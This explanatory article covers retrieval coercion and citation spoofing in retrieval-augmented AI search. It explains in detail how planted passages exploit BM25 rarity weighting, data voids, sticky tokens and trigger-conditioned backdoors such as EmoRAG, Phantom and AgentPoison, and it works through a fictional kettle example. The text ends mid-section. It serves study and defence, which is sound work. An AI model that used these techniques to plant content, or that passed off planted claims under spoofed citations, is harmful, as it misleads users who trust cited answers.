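# Citation Spoofing and Retrieval Coercion: How Rare Tokens and Adversarial Strings Steer AI Search, and How to Detect It

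## What are citation spoofing and retrieval coercion?

Many AI systems now answer questions by fetching related documents, passing them to a language model, and showing the model's answer with links to its sources. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The textbook chapter *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) presents RAG as a remedy for language models' fabricated facts, lack of access to private documents, and outdated information.

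RAG also gives anyone who can get a document into the searched collection some chance of influencing the answer and the source cited beneath it. Retrieval coercion means making the search step rank such a document higher than its usefulness to the reader warrants. Citation spoofing means making the answer cite an invented source, a wrong source or the attacker's own source as if it were sound support.

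### One question through a RAG system

Take a question about an invented product: "Can I descale a Tervolo 3 kettle with vinegar?" The manufacturer's manual recommends diluted vinegar. A company that sells descaling powder would prefer people to believe that vinegar ruins the heating element.

Before receiving any questions, the system splits its documents into chunks measured in tokens, the words or word fragments in which a model reads text. Common words usually have their own token, while uncommon words break into several, according to *COMS 4705*, a Columbia University course on language processing. So "kettle" is probably one token and "Tervolo" probably three or four. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens, with a 400-token overlap between neighbouring chunks, so a 2,000-token manual becomes four chunks. The search scores each chunk separately,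 so an attacker needs only one that scores well, and the rest of the page can be about anything.

The retriever scores the chunks against the question and returns the highest-scoring ones. A keyword retriever scores them by the words they share with the question. Its standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to words found in few documents, so "Tervolo" counts for far more than "can". This method doesn't match synonyms, so a page on removing limescale with acetic acid would score close to zero even though it would answer the question well. Jurafsky and Martin call this the vocabulary mismatch problem.

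A dense retriever uses embeddings to get around this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a model is trained to give texts with similar meanings embeddings that are close together. OpenAI's file search tool uses 256 numbers per chunk by default, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), the manual's is (0.96, 0.28), and that of a recipe for pickled onions is (1, 0). The retriever scores each text by multiplying its numbers by the question's, position by position, and adding the results. The manual scores 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80, and the recipe scores 0.60. (This sum is the dot product. Because all these lists have length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, the other common similarity score.) If the powder company adds a planted passage with the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the passage scores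 0.96 and ranks first even if it is false, because the calculation doesn't check whether a text is true.

In Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, the whole step fits on one line:

$$R(q, \mathcal{D}) = \operatorname{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

$q$ is the question, $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of $N$ documents (or chunks) $D_i$, $E$ the encoder that produces embeddings, $\sigma$ the similarity score and $k$ the number of results. The powder company cannot change $E$, $\sigma$ or $k$ and can only add another $D_i$.

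Keyword and dense scores can disagree sharply. OpenAI gives the example of the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 has 0% keyword similarity to the question and 65% semantic similarity, while a sentence about eating a moon cake has 40% keyword similarity and 28% semantic similarity. Many products therefore use both kinds of score, which is called hybrid retrieval. OpenAI merges the two rankings using reciprocal rank fusion, which is based on a chunk's position in each list, and developers can set how much each list counts.

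Two further steps can disrupt an attack. OpenAI's tools can rewrite the question before searching. In one of the guide's examples, a request for the height of the "main office building" becomes "primary office building height", so an attacker who had relied on the word "main" would lose that match. A second model, called a reranker, may also reorder the results. It reads the query together with each retrieved passage, which captures more of the meaning than comparing two embeddings made separately. Running it over a whole collection takes too much computation, so a less demanding method picks the candidates and the reranker sorts them.

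The system then puts the top few chunks into the prompt, at most 20 by default in OpenAI's file search tool. The language model writes the answer one token at a time, each according to probabilities that depend on the chunks, the question and the answer so far. In the dominant design, described in *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026), the model generates the citations as part of the answer. The system labels the chunks, the model writes a label such as "S2" in square brackets after a claim, and the interface turns the label into a link. Other systems add the citations after the draft is finished. Neither design guarantees that a citation points to the chunk the claim came from.

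The same next-token probabilities can also be used to calculate perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts an existing text. If the model gives every token in a passage a one-in-ten chance, the passage has a perplexity of 10. If each chance is one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. Garbled text has high perplexity, so people looking for machine-optimised spam in a collection often check perplexity first.

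### Getting retrieved, then getting cited

The powder company must first get its page among those few chunks. It could use the kettle's name, an uncommon word that ties the planted passage to queries containing it (a rare-token anchor). It could add an adversarial string, which is a token sequence optimised to raise the passage's retrieval score. Or it could just write clearly about kettles and vinegar. This last option makes the boundary of the concept unclear, because honest companies also word their pages so that search engines will find them. The clause about usefulness to the reader separates coercion from ordinary search optimisation, but applying it requires a judgement about the page that a similarity score doesn't provide.

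Guo treats three conditions as necessary for the full attack: the system retrieves the attacker's source, the model produces the false answer, and the model attaches the citation the attacker wants. Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeds. Suppose, with made-up rates, that the planted passage reaches the prompt in 90% of attempts, the model repeats its claim in 60% of those, and it attaches the desired citation in half of the cases where it repeats the claim. The attack success rate is then 90% for retrieval, 54% for the answer and 27% for the citation. Readers therefore need to know which of these goals a reported success rate measures.

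MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit still updates, has the closest thing to an official definition of citation spoofing. Its entry AML.T0067.000, "Citations", covers adversaries who manipulate the citations in a response to make it appear trustworthy, and lists three variants. Each can affect the answer to the kettle question.

With a wrong citation, the assistant answers that vinegar ruins the heating element and links to the manufacturer's manual. The manual is real and covers descaling, but it contains the opposite advice. If the claim came from the powder company's page, this is citation laundering, in which a false claim from a planted passage is credited to a trusted source that does not support it. A reader who opens the manual and finds the relevant paragraph will catch the error.

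With an invented citation, the assistant gives the same answer but credits "Tervolo Service Bulletin 14", which doesn't exist. A reader who looks for the bulletin will find nothing, unless someone has since created it. MITRE has a separate entry, "Publish Hallucinated Entities", for adversaries who notice a model inventing a particular web address or software package and then create it themselves.

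MITRE describes the remaining variant as "providing the right citation but for adversary-provided data". Here the assistant links to the powder company's kettle-care page, which contains the exact claim in the answer. Because the citation is accurate, comparing the claim with the cited text won't reveal the problem. Readers have to judge the page's reliability themselves, although many hoped the assistant had already done so.

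Guo says ATLAS has a fourth category, "authority bias", but MITRE's entry has only these three. The parent entry also doesn't quite fit Guo's planted source, because it describes an adversary who uses prompts to manipulate parts of a response, and the planted source contains no instruction to the model. MITRE grades the citation technique "Demonstrated" and grades jailbreaks, which get a model to drop its safety rules, "Realized".

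### What the attacker can and cannot do

The usual attacker is a contributor with no special access. Guo assumes someone who controls exactly one source, such as a maintained page or an uploaded document, and can write anything in it that still reads naturally. The attacker cannot control the question, the model, the retriever, the prompt or any other source, and at least one other source supports the correct answer. In the kettle case, the powder company can publish a page or post on a forum, but it cannot edit the manual or remove it from the results.

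How hard it is to place text depends on the collection. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) call this difficulty the content-injection barrier in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, noting that anyone can publish on the web. The barrier is low if an AI search engine relies on forum posts and high if it relies on a manufacturer's own site. Private collections are also vulnerable. MITRE lists email, shared document folders and support tickets among the ways in, and outsiders may be able to fill these with text that a company's assistant later indexes.

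Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they can see the retriever's internals and compute which changes to a passage would raise its score. In a black-box attack, they see only inputs and outputs, as is usually the case with a commercial product. Attackers seldom know the exact question a user will ask. A kettle owner might type "descale", "clean" or "get the white stuff off". In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate attacks on a known, fixed set of questions from attacks with an aggregate target, such as every future question about one product. They put 31 of 64 attack papers in the aggregate group, though that count includes attempts to extract private data as well as to steer answers.

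### Problems that look similar

Models can produce bad references even when no one is attacking them. *New sources of inaccuracy* describes hallucinations as plausible but false outputs that can arise without any human intent to deceive. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, separates ghost references, where the cited work does not exist, from citation unfaithfulness, where a real work does not support the claim. These match two of MITRE's variants almost exactly except in their cause, which a reader usually cannot identify from the answer alone.

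Wrong citations are common even without an attack. Tay reports that Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated citation at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Tay traces almost all such fabrications to general-purpose chatbots used without search. Adding search does not ensure correct citations. Guo puts citation correctness for long RAG answers at roughly 0.1 to 0.4 on open-domain benchmarks, with no attacker involved. A wrong citation is therefore weak evidence of an attack. To demonstrate an attack, an investigator would need to find the planted passage and show that it changed the answer.

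A more closely related attack is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places commands to the model inside content that the system will retrieve, sometimes in text too small or pale for a human to notice. The powder company's page instead makes a false statement about vinegar, which the model repeats as it would a true one. Because the page contains no commands, a filter that looks for them would not flag it.

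Both attacks depend on getting the planted text retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* reports that ordinary queries rarely retrieve hidden instructions that haven't been optimised for search. It proposes that attackers split the planted text into one fragment that secures retrieval and another that carries the payload. Results about the retrieval fragment are therefore relevant to citation spoofing too, even when the experiments were about hidden instructions.

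Tampering with training is a less closely related attack. An attacker with access to the training process can build a hidden association into the retriever or the language model, so that a certain phrase always brings up certain documents. Tran and colleagues call this a training-time backdoor. Corpus poisoning, the established name for adding planted passages to a searched collection, leaves the models unchanged. The two attacks can look alike, because a planted document can also go unretrieved until a particular phrase appears. *Phantom* (2024) presents a single malicious document that is retrieved only when a user's query contains a chosen sequence of tokens, and the attacker changes only the collection.

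### Which names are established

"Retrieval coercion" and "citation spoofing" are descriptive labels, so a literature search for either will find little. Researchers use other terms for these attacks. Tran and colleagues write of corpus poisoning. Xu and colleagues, who classified 135 works, prefer knowledge poisoning, and 42 of their 64 attack papers begin with it. They also have a category called retrieval result manipulation, which covers changes to the query, the ranking or the retriever, so it is not a synonym for retrieval coercion. They count a planted passage that rises in the ranking because of its own wording as poisoning. MITRE categorizes the attacks differently. It uses "Retrieval Content Crafting" for writing text so that queries will find it, "RAG Poisoning" for getting it into the index, and "False RAG Entry Injection" for hiding a fake document, which may carry its own title,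 author and date, inside an ordinary one.

Fewer terms are established for attacks on citations. MITRE's entry gives "citation manipulation" some standing, but it is too early to call "citation laundering" settled, since Guo uses it for an attack presented as the first of its kind. Separate researchers have mostly studied the two halves of the attack, retrieval and citation. Guo's main experiments hold the retrieved sources fixed and exclude ranking manipulation, while most of the poisoning literature covers the answer but not the citation.

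"Rare-token anchor" is also a descriptive label. The closest established word is "trigger", though a trigger need not be a secret phrase that no ordinary user would type. Tran and colleagues describe a method called AIP that uses a rare but natural phrase. For a kettle owner, the product's name would work.

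## Why does one rare word count for so much in keyword search?

A rare product name such as "Tervolo" can bring a planted passage into the results. BM25 weights rare words far more heavily than common ones, so a page that shares only the name with the query can outrank a page that shares every other word.

### The BM25 formula

BM25 scores a document $d$ against a query $q$ by adding up one contribution for each query word $t$:

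$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{L_d}{\bar{L}}\right)}$$

$N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. $f_t$ is how often the word occurs in this document, $L_d$ is the document's length, and $\bar{L}$ is the average length. Engineers choose $k_1$ and $b$. *Class BM25Similarity*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source search library Apache Lucene, gives defaults of 1.2 and 0.75 and uses the same form of the logarithm as above. Some versions of the formula omit the 1 inside the logarithm, which would change the 2.3 in the example below to 2.2. Others omit the factor $k_1+1$, which shrinks every score by the same proportion and doesn't change the ranking.

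The logarithm is the inverse document frequency, which measures rarity. In a collection of a million documents, all of average length, a word that appears in 100,000 of them has a weight of ln(10), or about 2.3. If "Tervolo" appears in four (the manual, a review, a notice to the manufacturer's shareholders and the powder company's page), its weight is about 12.3. Each tenfold drop in the number of documents adds roughly 2.3. This design is sensible when nobody is trying to manipulate the rankings, because the word "can" is almost no help in finding pages useful to a kettle owner, while "Tervolo" narrows a million candidates to four.

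Take the question "Can I descale a Tervolo 3 kettle with vinegar?" and ignore "I", "a" and "3". Suppose "can", "descale", "kettle", "with" and "vinegar" each appear in 100,000 documents. A good general guide to descaling kettles with vinegar that uses each of those words once scores 5 × 2.3, or about 11.5. If the shareholders' notice contains "Tervolo" once and none of the other words, it scores 12.3 and ranks above the guide.

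The fraction on the right of the formula handles repetition. Each further occurrence of a word adds less than the one before, an effect called saturation, and $k_1$ controls how quickly the gains shrink. With $k_1$ = 1.2 and a document of average length, the contributions are:

| Occurrences in the document | Word in 100,000 documents | Word in 4 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 16.9 |
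| 5 | 4.1 | 21.8 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 24.2 |
| Upper limit | 5.1 | 27.1 |

However often a page repeated "kettle", its score for that word would never exceed about 5.1, less than half the score for a single "Tervolo". Repeating "Tervolo" raises the score more, with a second mention adding 4.6.

The remaining part, controlled by $b$, adjusts for length. Long documents match more queries by accident, so BM25 discounts their matches. With $b$ = 0.75, one mention of "Tervolo" adds 15.5 to the score of a document half the average length and 5.5 to the score of one four times the average. A short page about a single product therefore has an advantage over a long catalogue that mentions it once. Splitting documents into chunks of equal size removes most of this advantage, though a page shorter than a chunk keeps some of it.

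All four Tervolo pages contain the rare word, so their order depends on repetition, length and the ordinary words. But the powder company may not need to rank first. If the system passes 20 chunks to the language model and only four documents contain the name, chunks from all four will probably be included.

Flooding the collection has a drawback for the attacker, because it makes the word less rare. If the powder company published another 996 pages containing "Tervolo", the word's weight would fall from 12.3 to about 6.9, which is still three times the weight of a common word.

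### How the rare word gets into the question

BM25 adds up contributions only for words in the query, so an attacker who plants a rare word depends on someone else to type it. If the kettle owner asks "Is vinegar safe for my kettle?", the name on the planted page contributes nothing. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) explains that BM25 works by exact term matching. A user who types "Tervollo" therefore also gets no match on the name unless another part of the system corrects the spelling.

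People often search for rare terms without any encouragement. They copy a new product's name from the box, or paste an error code from the screen because they don't know what else to search for. A careful user may also search for the title of a paper that a chatbot made up. But BM25 ignores word order, so the title gets special weight only if it contains an unusual word, such as a coined term.

Attackers can also introduce people to the word, a tactic that Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) call priming in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. In their example, an attacker posts on a forum for parents, claims that only a supplement called "Ulvexa" helped their child, and urges the others to look it up. A parent who then asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe feels they are doing independent research, but the attacker supplied the key word in the question. Such prompts to search are common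 on social media. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected 1.4 million different search queries from posts containing them.

### Data voids

A rare word is most useful to an attacker when hardly any genuine pages contain it. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) named this a "data void", meaning a search term for which relevant material is scarce, missing or deeply problematic.

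Their example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town. Bing recorded very few searches for it in February 2018, most of them probably by Golebiewski and boyd themselves. Search engines learn from earlier searches as well as from pages, and they had little of either for this name. Golebiewski and boyd therefore judged that a new page with modest optimisation could reach the first page of results fairly easily. On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led anyone to look beyond the first page.

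Search engines also had no good way of showing users that they had found nothing useful. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that they were built to return "something, anything". She had been reading forums where people discussed how to beat Google by capturing terms that few others used.

A void can also open suddenly. Almost nobody searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas community, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were working to link the town's name with "Antifa", and the association spread to search results and automatic suggestions. Newsweek then ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media, but the search page cut off the attribution, so a respectable magazine appeared to be stating the claim as fact.

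The longer edition of *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019) lists five types of void: breaking news, newly coined terms, outdated terms, familiar concepts under unfamiliar labels, and loaded or disturbing queries. Guerra and colleagues used this list to build 56 voids for chatbots that search the web. They invented harmless stories, checked that ChatGPT found little or nothing on them, and published one page for each. One coined term was "algorithmic sanctuary zones", supposedly places where sensors and automated decisions are switched off. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro short questions containing the relevant terms, in neutral, excited and skeptical tones.

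Of the 504 answers, 31% used, cited or listed the planted page, and 28.6% cited it. Guerra and colleagues found a warning or hedging in only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the planted content. Asking skeptically made a warning more likely but had no clear effect on whether the page appeared.

Where the page was hosted mattered most, because a rare word can't help until the search engine has a record of the page. Fifteen of the pages were on new web addresses that nobody had submitted to a search engine, and none of them appeared in any answer. The rest were either on an established site or on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google by hand, and their success rate was 42.3%.

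Coined terms did not do significantly better than the average void. Breaking news did, with about 3.6 times the average odds of success, while loaded questions had about 0.3 times the average odds. All 56 topics were voids, so these results compare kinds of scarcity and don't count against the idea that rarity is what counts. Guerra and colleagues did not test the same stories on well-covered topics, so the experiment shows that one page in a void can be enough, but not how much of the success came from the void.

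In a smaller test that comes closer to the keyword effect, the researchers rewrote the neutral questions to include two phrases from the planted page, as a well-primed user might. Success rose from 28.6% to 39.3% for ChatGPT, from 32.1% to 39.3% for Gemini, and from 32.1% to 37.5% for Sonar Pro. These are gains of only three to six voids out of 56, but the increase in all three systems is consistent with keyword matching. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their ranking resembles BM25. Simply repeating keywords seems unlikely to help, since a separate analysis of pages that ChatGPT had or had not retrieved found that keyword stuffing was associated with lower odds of retrieval.

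Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, give some reason to think that ordinary users rarely encounter these gaps. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts based on Russian disinformation to four chatbots, repeating them to get 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% linked to the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. The 34 answers with such links came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. They take this as evidence of information gaps, and against the theory that Russia had successfully "groomed" the models by flooding the web with false stories. I would not put too much weight on the contrast, since someone had to write the pages that filled the gaps, and 13 prompts is a small sample.

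Another rough measure comes from the warning banners Google has placed above results it considers irrelevant, unreliable or fast-changing. Robertson and colleagues ran their 1.4 million queries three times between October 2023 and September 2024, and about 1% produced a banner, nearly all of them about relevance. Banners about unreliable results appeared on 0.021% of queries in the first round and on none in the last. They disappeared in August 2024, although the quality of the results had barely changed. A model the researchers trained to recognise such voids found 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked, or 0.44% to 1.16% of all result pages. Because the queries came from social media posts, the share among everyday searches could be quite different.

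### What happens when planted text copies the query

The ranking method is hidden in the experiments on public chatbots. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) instead tested known retrievers on two fixed collections. SciFact has 5,183 scientific documents and 300 test queries, and NFCorpus has 3,633 documents on nutrition and medicine and 323 queries. For each query, the researchers planted five documents that repeated the whole query, followed by text from a benchmark of hidden instructions. Five documents are about 0.10% of SciFact and 0.14% of NFCorpus, but the attacker has to know the exact query in advance, which few real attackers would.

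They counted how often at least one planted document reached the top ten. This attack success rate covers retrieval only, because no language model wrote an answer. They also measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top.

| Retriever | SciFact: planted text in top ten | SciFact: ranking quality | NFCorpus: planted text in top ten | NFCorpus: ranking quality |
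|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 0.662 → 0.255 | 87.6% | 0.308 → 0.181 |
| Hybrid | 100% | 0.465 → 0.183 | 91.0% | 0.267 → 0.160 |
| Dense (BGE-small) | 100% | 0.713 → 0.271 | 98.8% | 0.345 → 0.205 |

The hidden instructions made almost no difference to BM25. This fits the formula, in which words outside the query can affect a document's score only through its length. Hybrid retrieval offered no protection here, but the system tested combined BM25 with latent semantic analysis, which is older and represents meaning less well than modern embeddings, so the result is only weak evidence about current hybrid systems.

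One planted document was nearly as effective as five at reaching the top ten. With the hybrid retriever, a single copy got there for every SciFact query and for 88.9% of NFCorpus queries. Additional copies mainly pushed genuine documents down the ranking. With five copies, 54.7% of SciFact queries still had at least one relevant document in the top ten, so a language model would often have received both the planted text and good evidence.

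Sung and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows only some of a query's useful words, meaning those left after removing very short words and common ones such as "the". On the 162 SciFact queries with at least eight useful words, planted documents containing two of a query's useful words, chosen at random, reached the hybrid retriever's top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, which were on average 39.7% of the useful words in the query, they reached it 89.5% of the time.

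The researchers warn against reading the corresponding NFCorpus figures, 84.8% and 90.1%, as proof that a small hint is enough, because NFCorpus queries have only 2.48 useful words on average. A two-word hint reveals the whole query in 57.6% of cases, and a four-word hint does so in 90.7%. People often type short queries into search boxes too, so an attacker who guesses a product name and one verb may already have most of the question.

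These partial tests do not isolate the effect of rarity. Their planted documents used randomly chosen words that already had to occur in the clean collection, so none could be a newly invented name. The researchers also kept each word's weight fixed after adding the planted documents, so flooding the collection with a word could not dilute its weight.

The dense retriever doesn't use BM25's word weights, so they cannot explain its results. Planted documents that contained only the query reached the dense retriever's top ten for every query in both collections. A copy of a question has nearly the same embedding as the question, whether or not its words are rare.

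## What do rare and abnormal tokens do in embedding search?

A dense retriever has no equivalent of BM25's rarity weight, so adding 996 more pages that name the Tervolo would not change the embeddings of the question or the existing pages. Any influence a rare word has comes from how the embedding model turns it into numbers.

Suppose the model splits "Can I descale a Tervolo 3 kettle with vinegar?" into 12 tokens, three of which are fragments of "Tervolo". The model starts with a list of numbers for each token, adjusts each list based on the others (attention), and combines the results into one embedding (pooling), often by averaging them. The fragments also occur in many other words, and if the kettle is newer than the model's training data, the model can't have learned that together they name a product.

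A rough calculation shows how averaging dilutes a name. It ignores attention and treats all tokens as equally important and unrelated to one another. The same question about another kettle, whose name also has three fragments, would share nine of the 12 tokens and have a similarity of 0.75. A sentence of the same length that shared only "Tervolo" would score 0.25. By contrast, in the earlier BM25 example, one mention of the name supplied just over half the points available to a page that used each query word once (12.3 of 23.8). Real embedding models don't treat tokens equally, but they give names more weight only if training teaches them to.

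### Do dense retrievers find rare names?

In 2021, embedding search often failed on questions about rare names. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) turned facts from the database Wikidata into plain questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" and checked whether a retriever's top 20 passages contained the answer. DPR, a widely used dense (embedding-based) retriever, succeeded on 49.7% of these questions, and BM25, which matches keywords, succeeded on 72.0%. On an established set of real search questions, DPR had beaten BM25 by 80.1% to 64.4%. DPR did well on the most common names but quickly got worse as names became rarer, while BM25 was less sensitive to rarity.

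Rarity was only part of the problem. The researchers gave DPR extra training on birthplace questions about other people, whose names shared no tokens with those in the test. Its accuracy on birthplace questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%. Most of the gain came from retraining the part that embeds passages. Before that, the embeddings of passages that answered birthplace questions were close together, which made it hard to find the passage about the right person.

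A dense retriever can also learn to match words. In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021), dense models trained to imitate keyword search found the answer for 68.4% to 69.4% of the same kind of questions, compared with 70.8% for BM25.

Newer embedding models have narrowed the gap on one of two standard tests. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, measured how often the answer appeared in the top ten passages:

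| Retriever | PopQA: rare names | PopQA: common names | EntityQuestions: rare names | EntityQuestions: common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Gemma | 53.8% | 88.7% | 49.3% | 70.5% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 81.3% | 54.6% | 62.7% |

RPDR is an older dense model that researchers retrained on synthetic questions about rare names. They kept only questions whose text a second model could reconstruct from the embedding, which meant the name had survived pooling. When they chose the extra questions at random instead, the model scored 66.8% on PopQA's rare names, still better than BM25. Suitable training can therefore fix much of the weakness, although RPDR still struggled with unusually spelled names. Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, also found large gains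 from giving a retriever separate information about the people and things named in a text.

Not every missed name can be attributed to rarity. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether searching for a related subject would place a randomly chosen Wikipedia subject in the top 50 of 800 candidates. With the retriever Contriever, it did so about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers could partly predict from a subject's embedding whether a retriever would miss it, but they had not sorted the subjects by rarity.

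Dense retrievers make some use of uncommon words. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) compared methods for searching code and grouped queries by how distinctive the words they shared with the correct file were. Dense search led BM25 by 0.217 in the least distinctive quarter of queries and by 0.050 in the most distinctive quarter. The paper also replaced the five rarest tokens that each query shared with the correct file, and both dense search and BM25 did worse. Most of those tokens were ordinary words, so replacing them may also have removed some of the query's meaning.

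For the powder company, this makes "Tervolo" less reliable for matching pages in dense search than in BM25. But the manufacturer's manual also gains less from containing the word, so a planted page that copies the rest of the question may have less competition.

### Sticky tokens

Some tokens affect similarity in ways that have little to do with their meaning. Participants in a 2024 competition on the data science site Kaggle noticed that adding certain tokens to a sentence made it look more similar to an unrelated one. *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied these tokens systematically and named them sticky tokens.

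Their main example is a Romanian word in the base version of Sentence-T5, an embedding model. Adding it repeatedly to one sentence in each of many pairs made the similarities converge on about 0.8, whether they had started above or below that. This is also roughly the average similarity between two tokens in the model's vocabulary. Adding "and" had a much smaller effect.

The formal definition uses this average, $u$. A token $t$ is sticky if, for any two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$,

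$$\left|\text{Sim}\left(s_1,\, I(s_2,t,n)\right)-u\right|\le\epsilon$$

$I(s_2,t,n)$ is the second sentence with the token inserted $n$ times at the start, at the end or in random places, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted distance from the average similarity. For Sentence-T5 base, $\epsilon$ is about 0.11, so a sticky token must bring every pair's similarity to between roughly 0.69 and 0.91.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that this happens because these models' embeddings occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have fairly similar embeddings. If a sticky token moves a sentence's embedding towards the middle of the cone, it ends up about equally far from everything else. In Sentence-T5 base, they also found that sticky tokens received an unusually large share of the model's attention, and that the difference from normal tokens grew in the later layers.

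Testing every token on every pair of sentences would take too long, so their detector narrows the search in stages. It keeps only sentence pairs whose similarity is below $u$, and it discards tokens that don't correspond to readable text or that the tokenizer never actually produces. It then inserts each remaining token eight times into one sentence from each of five sampled pairs, and calculates a score:

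$$\text{score}(t)=\frac{M^{+}+\alpha F^{+}}{M^{-}+\beta F^{-}+\text{Sim}(s_1,t)+\gamma}$$

$M^{+}$ and $M^{-}$ are the total increases and decreases in similarity, and $F^{+}$ and $F^{-}$ are the shares of pairs whose similarity rose and fell. $\text{Sim}(s_1,t)$ lowers the score of a token that raises similarity only because it is related to the sentence. The other three symbols are small constants. The detector adds up each token's scores across insertion positions, shortlists the top 2% of tokens, and checks those against the definition using all retained pairs. On Sentence-T5 base, these settings had 92.1% agreement with a slower run that the researchers treated as correct.

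The detector found 868 sticky tokens in 40 model checkpoints (released versions of a model), between two and 103 in each. About 7% were control tokens, such as the marker for the end of a text, and 22% contained characters outside the standard English alphabet. Many of the rest were ordinary English words, so sticky tokens are not always rare, though Chen and colleagues suspect that limited training data explains some of them. Larger models did not consistently have fewer sticky tokens.

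To measure the effect on search, the researchers inserted tokens amounting to 10% of a text's length into the texts of standard benchmarks. These are some of the results for ranking quality (nDCG@10, here on a scale from 0 to 100):

| Embedding model | SciFact: original | SciFact: normal tokens | SciFact: sticky tokens | NFCorpus: original | NFCorpus: normal tokens | NFCorpus: sticky tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
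| Sentence-T5 base | 45.8 | 44.6 | 26.8 | 28.6 | 28.5 | 13.7 |
| Instructor base | 57.9 | 57.7 | 43.5 | 30.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| GTE-Qwen2 7B | 79.6 | 79.7 | 72.6 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 34.5 |
| E5 base | 71.9 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 37.0 |
| UAE Large | 73.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 37.6 | 37.7 | 37.8 |

Sentence-T5 lost 42% of its ranking quality on SciFact and 52% on NFCorpus, while E5 and UAE lost almost nothing.

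Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add sticky tokens to harmful documents so that they dominate the results for innocent questions, but they did not test this. It is doubtful that this would work, at least where good matches exist, because the tokens pull similarity scores towards the average. Suppose the kettle manual scores 0.90 for a question, a general descaling guide 0.85 and the pickled-onion recipe 0.70. Sticky tokens might lift an unrelated page from 0.70 to 0.80, which puts it above the recipe but below the manual and the guide. If the powder company's page already scored 0.93, the same tokens would lower its score and it would lose first place.

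Sticky tokens appear better suited to disrupting search than to capturing first place, but this is an inference, not a published result. A page with a score of 0.80 could still get into a list of 20 chunks, or even rank first in a data void. The detector can't settle this because it keeps only pairs that start below the average score, so it never checks whether a token also lowers high scores. The evidence that tokens lower high scores comes from the Sentence-T5 example and, less directly, from the retrieval losses.

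### Trigger-conditioned retrieval

A sticky token affects a passage whatever the user asks. In trigger-conditioned retrieval, by contrast, the system retrieves a planted passage only if the query contains a chosen token or phrase, so someone testing it with ordinary questions would see nothing wrong.

The simplest attack needs no optimisation. In *EmoRAG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an emoticon made of keyboard characters as the trigger. They planted five texts containing it in a large collection and added the same emoticon to unrelated questions. They scored retrieval with F1, which is 1 when the system returns all the planted texts and nothing else. Across six retrievers and three datasets, F1 was between 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.00 for the same questions without the emoticon.

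About 83% of the emoticons Zhou and colleagues tried had a similar effect, and none retrieved texts containing a different emoticon. An emoticon worked well at the start of the question but not at the end. Retrievers with more than seven billion parameters were the most affected, so using a bigger model is no protection. They attribute the effect partly to the rarity of emoticons in training data, which leaves models with unstable representations of them. A kettle owner would have no reason to type an emoticon, though, so an attacker would need some way to get it into the question.

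Two 2024 attacks, Phantom and AgentPoison, established the optimised version. AgentPoison targets AI agents, which look up earlier records while carrying out multi-step tasks. It searches for a trigger that gives queries and planted records similar embeddings, and assumes that the attacker can write directly to the agent's database.

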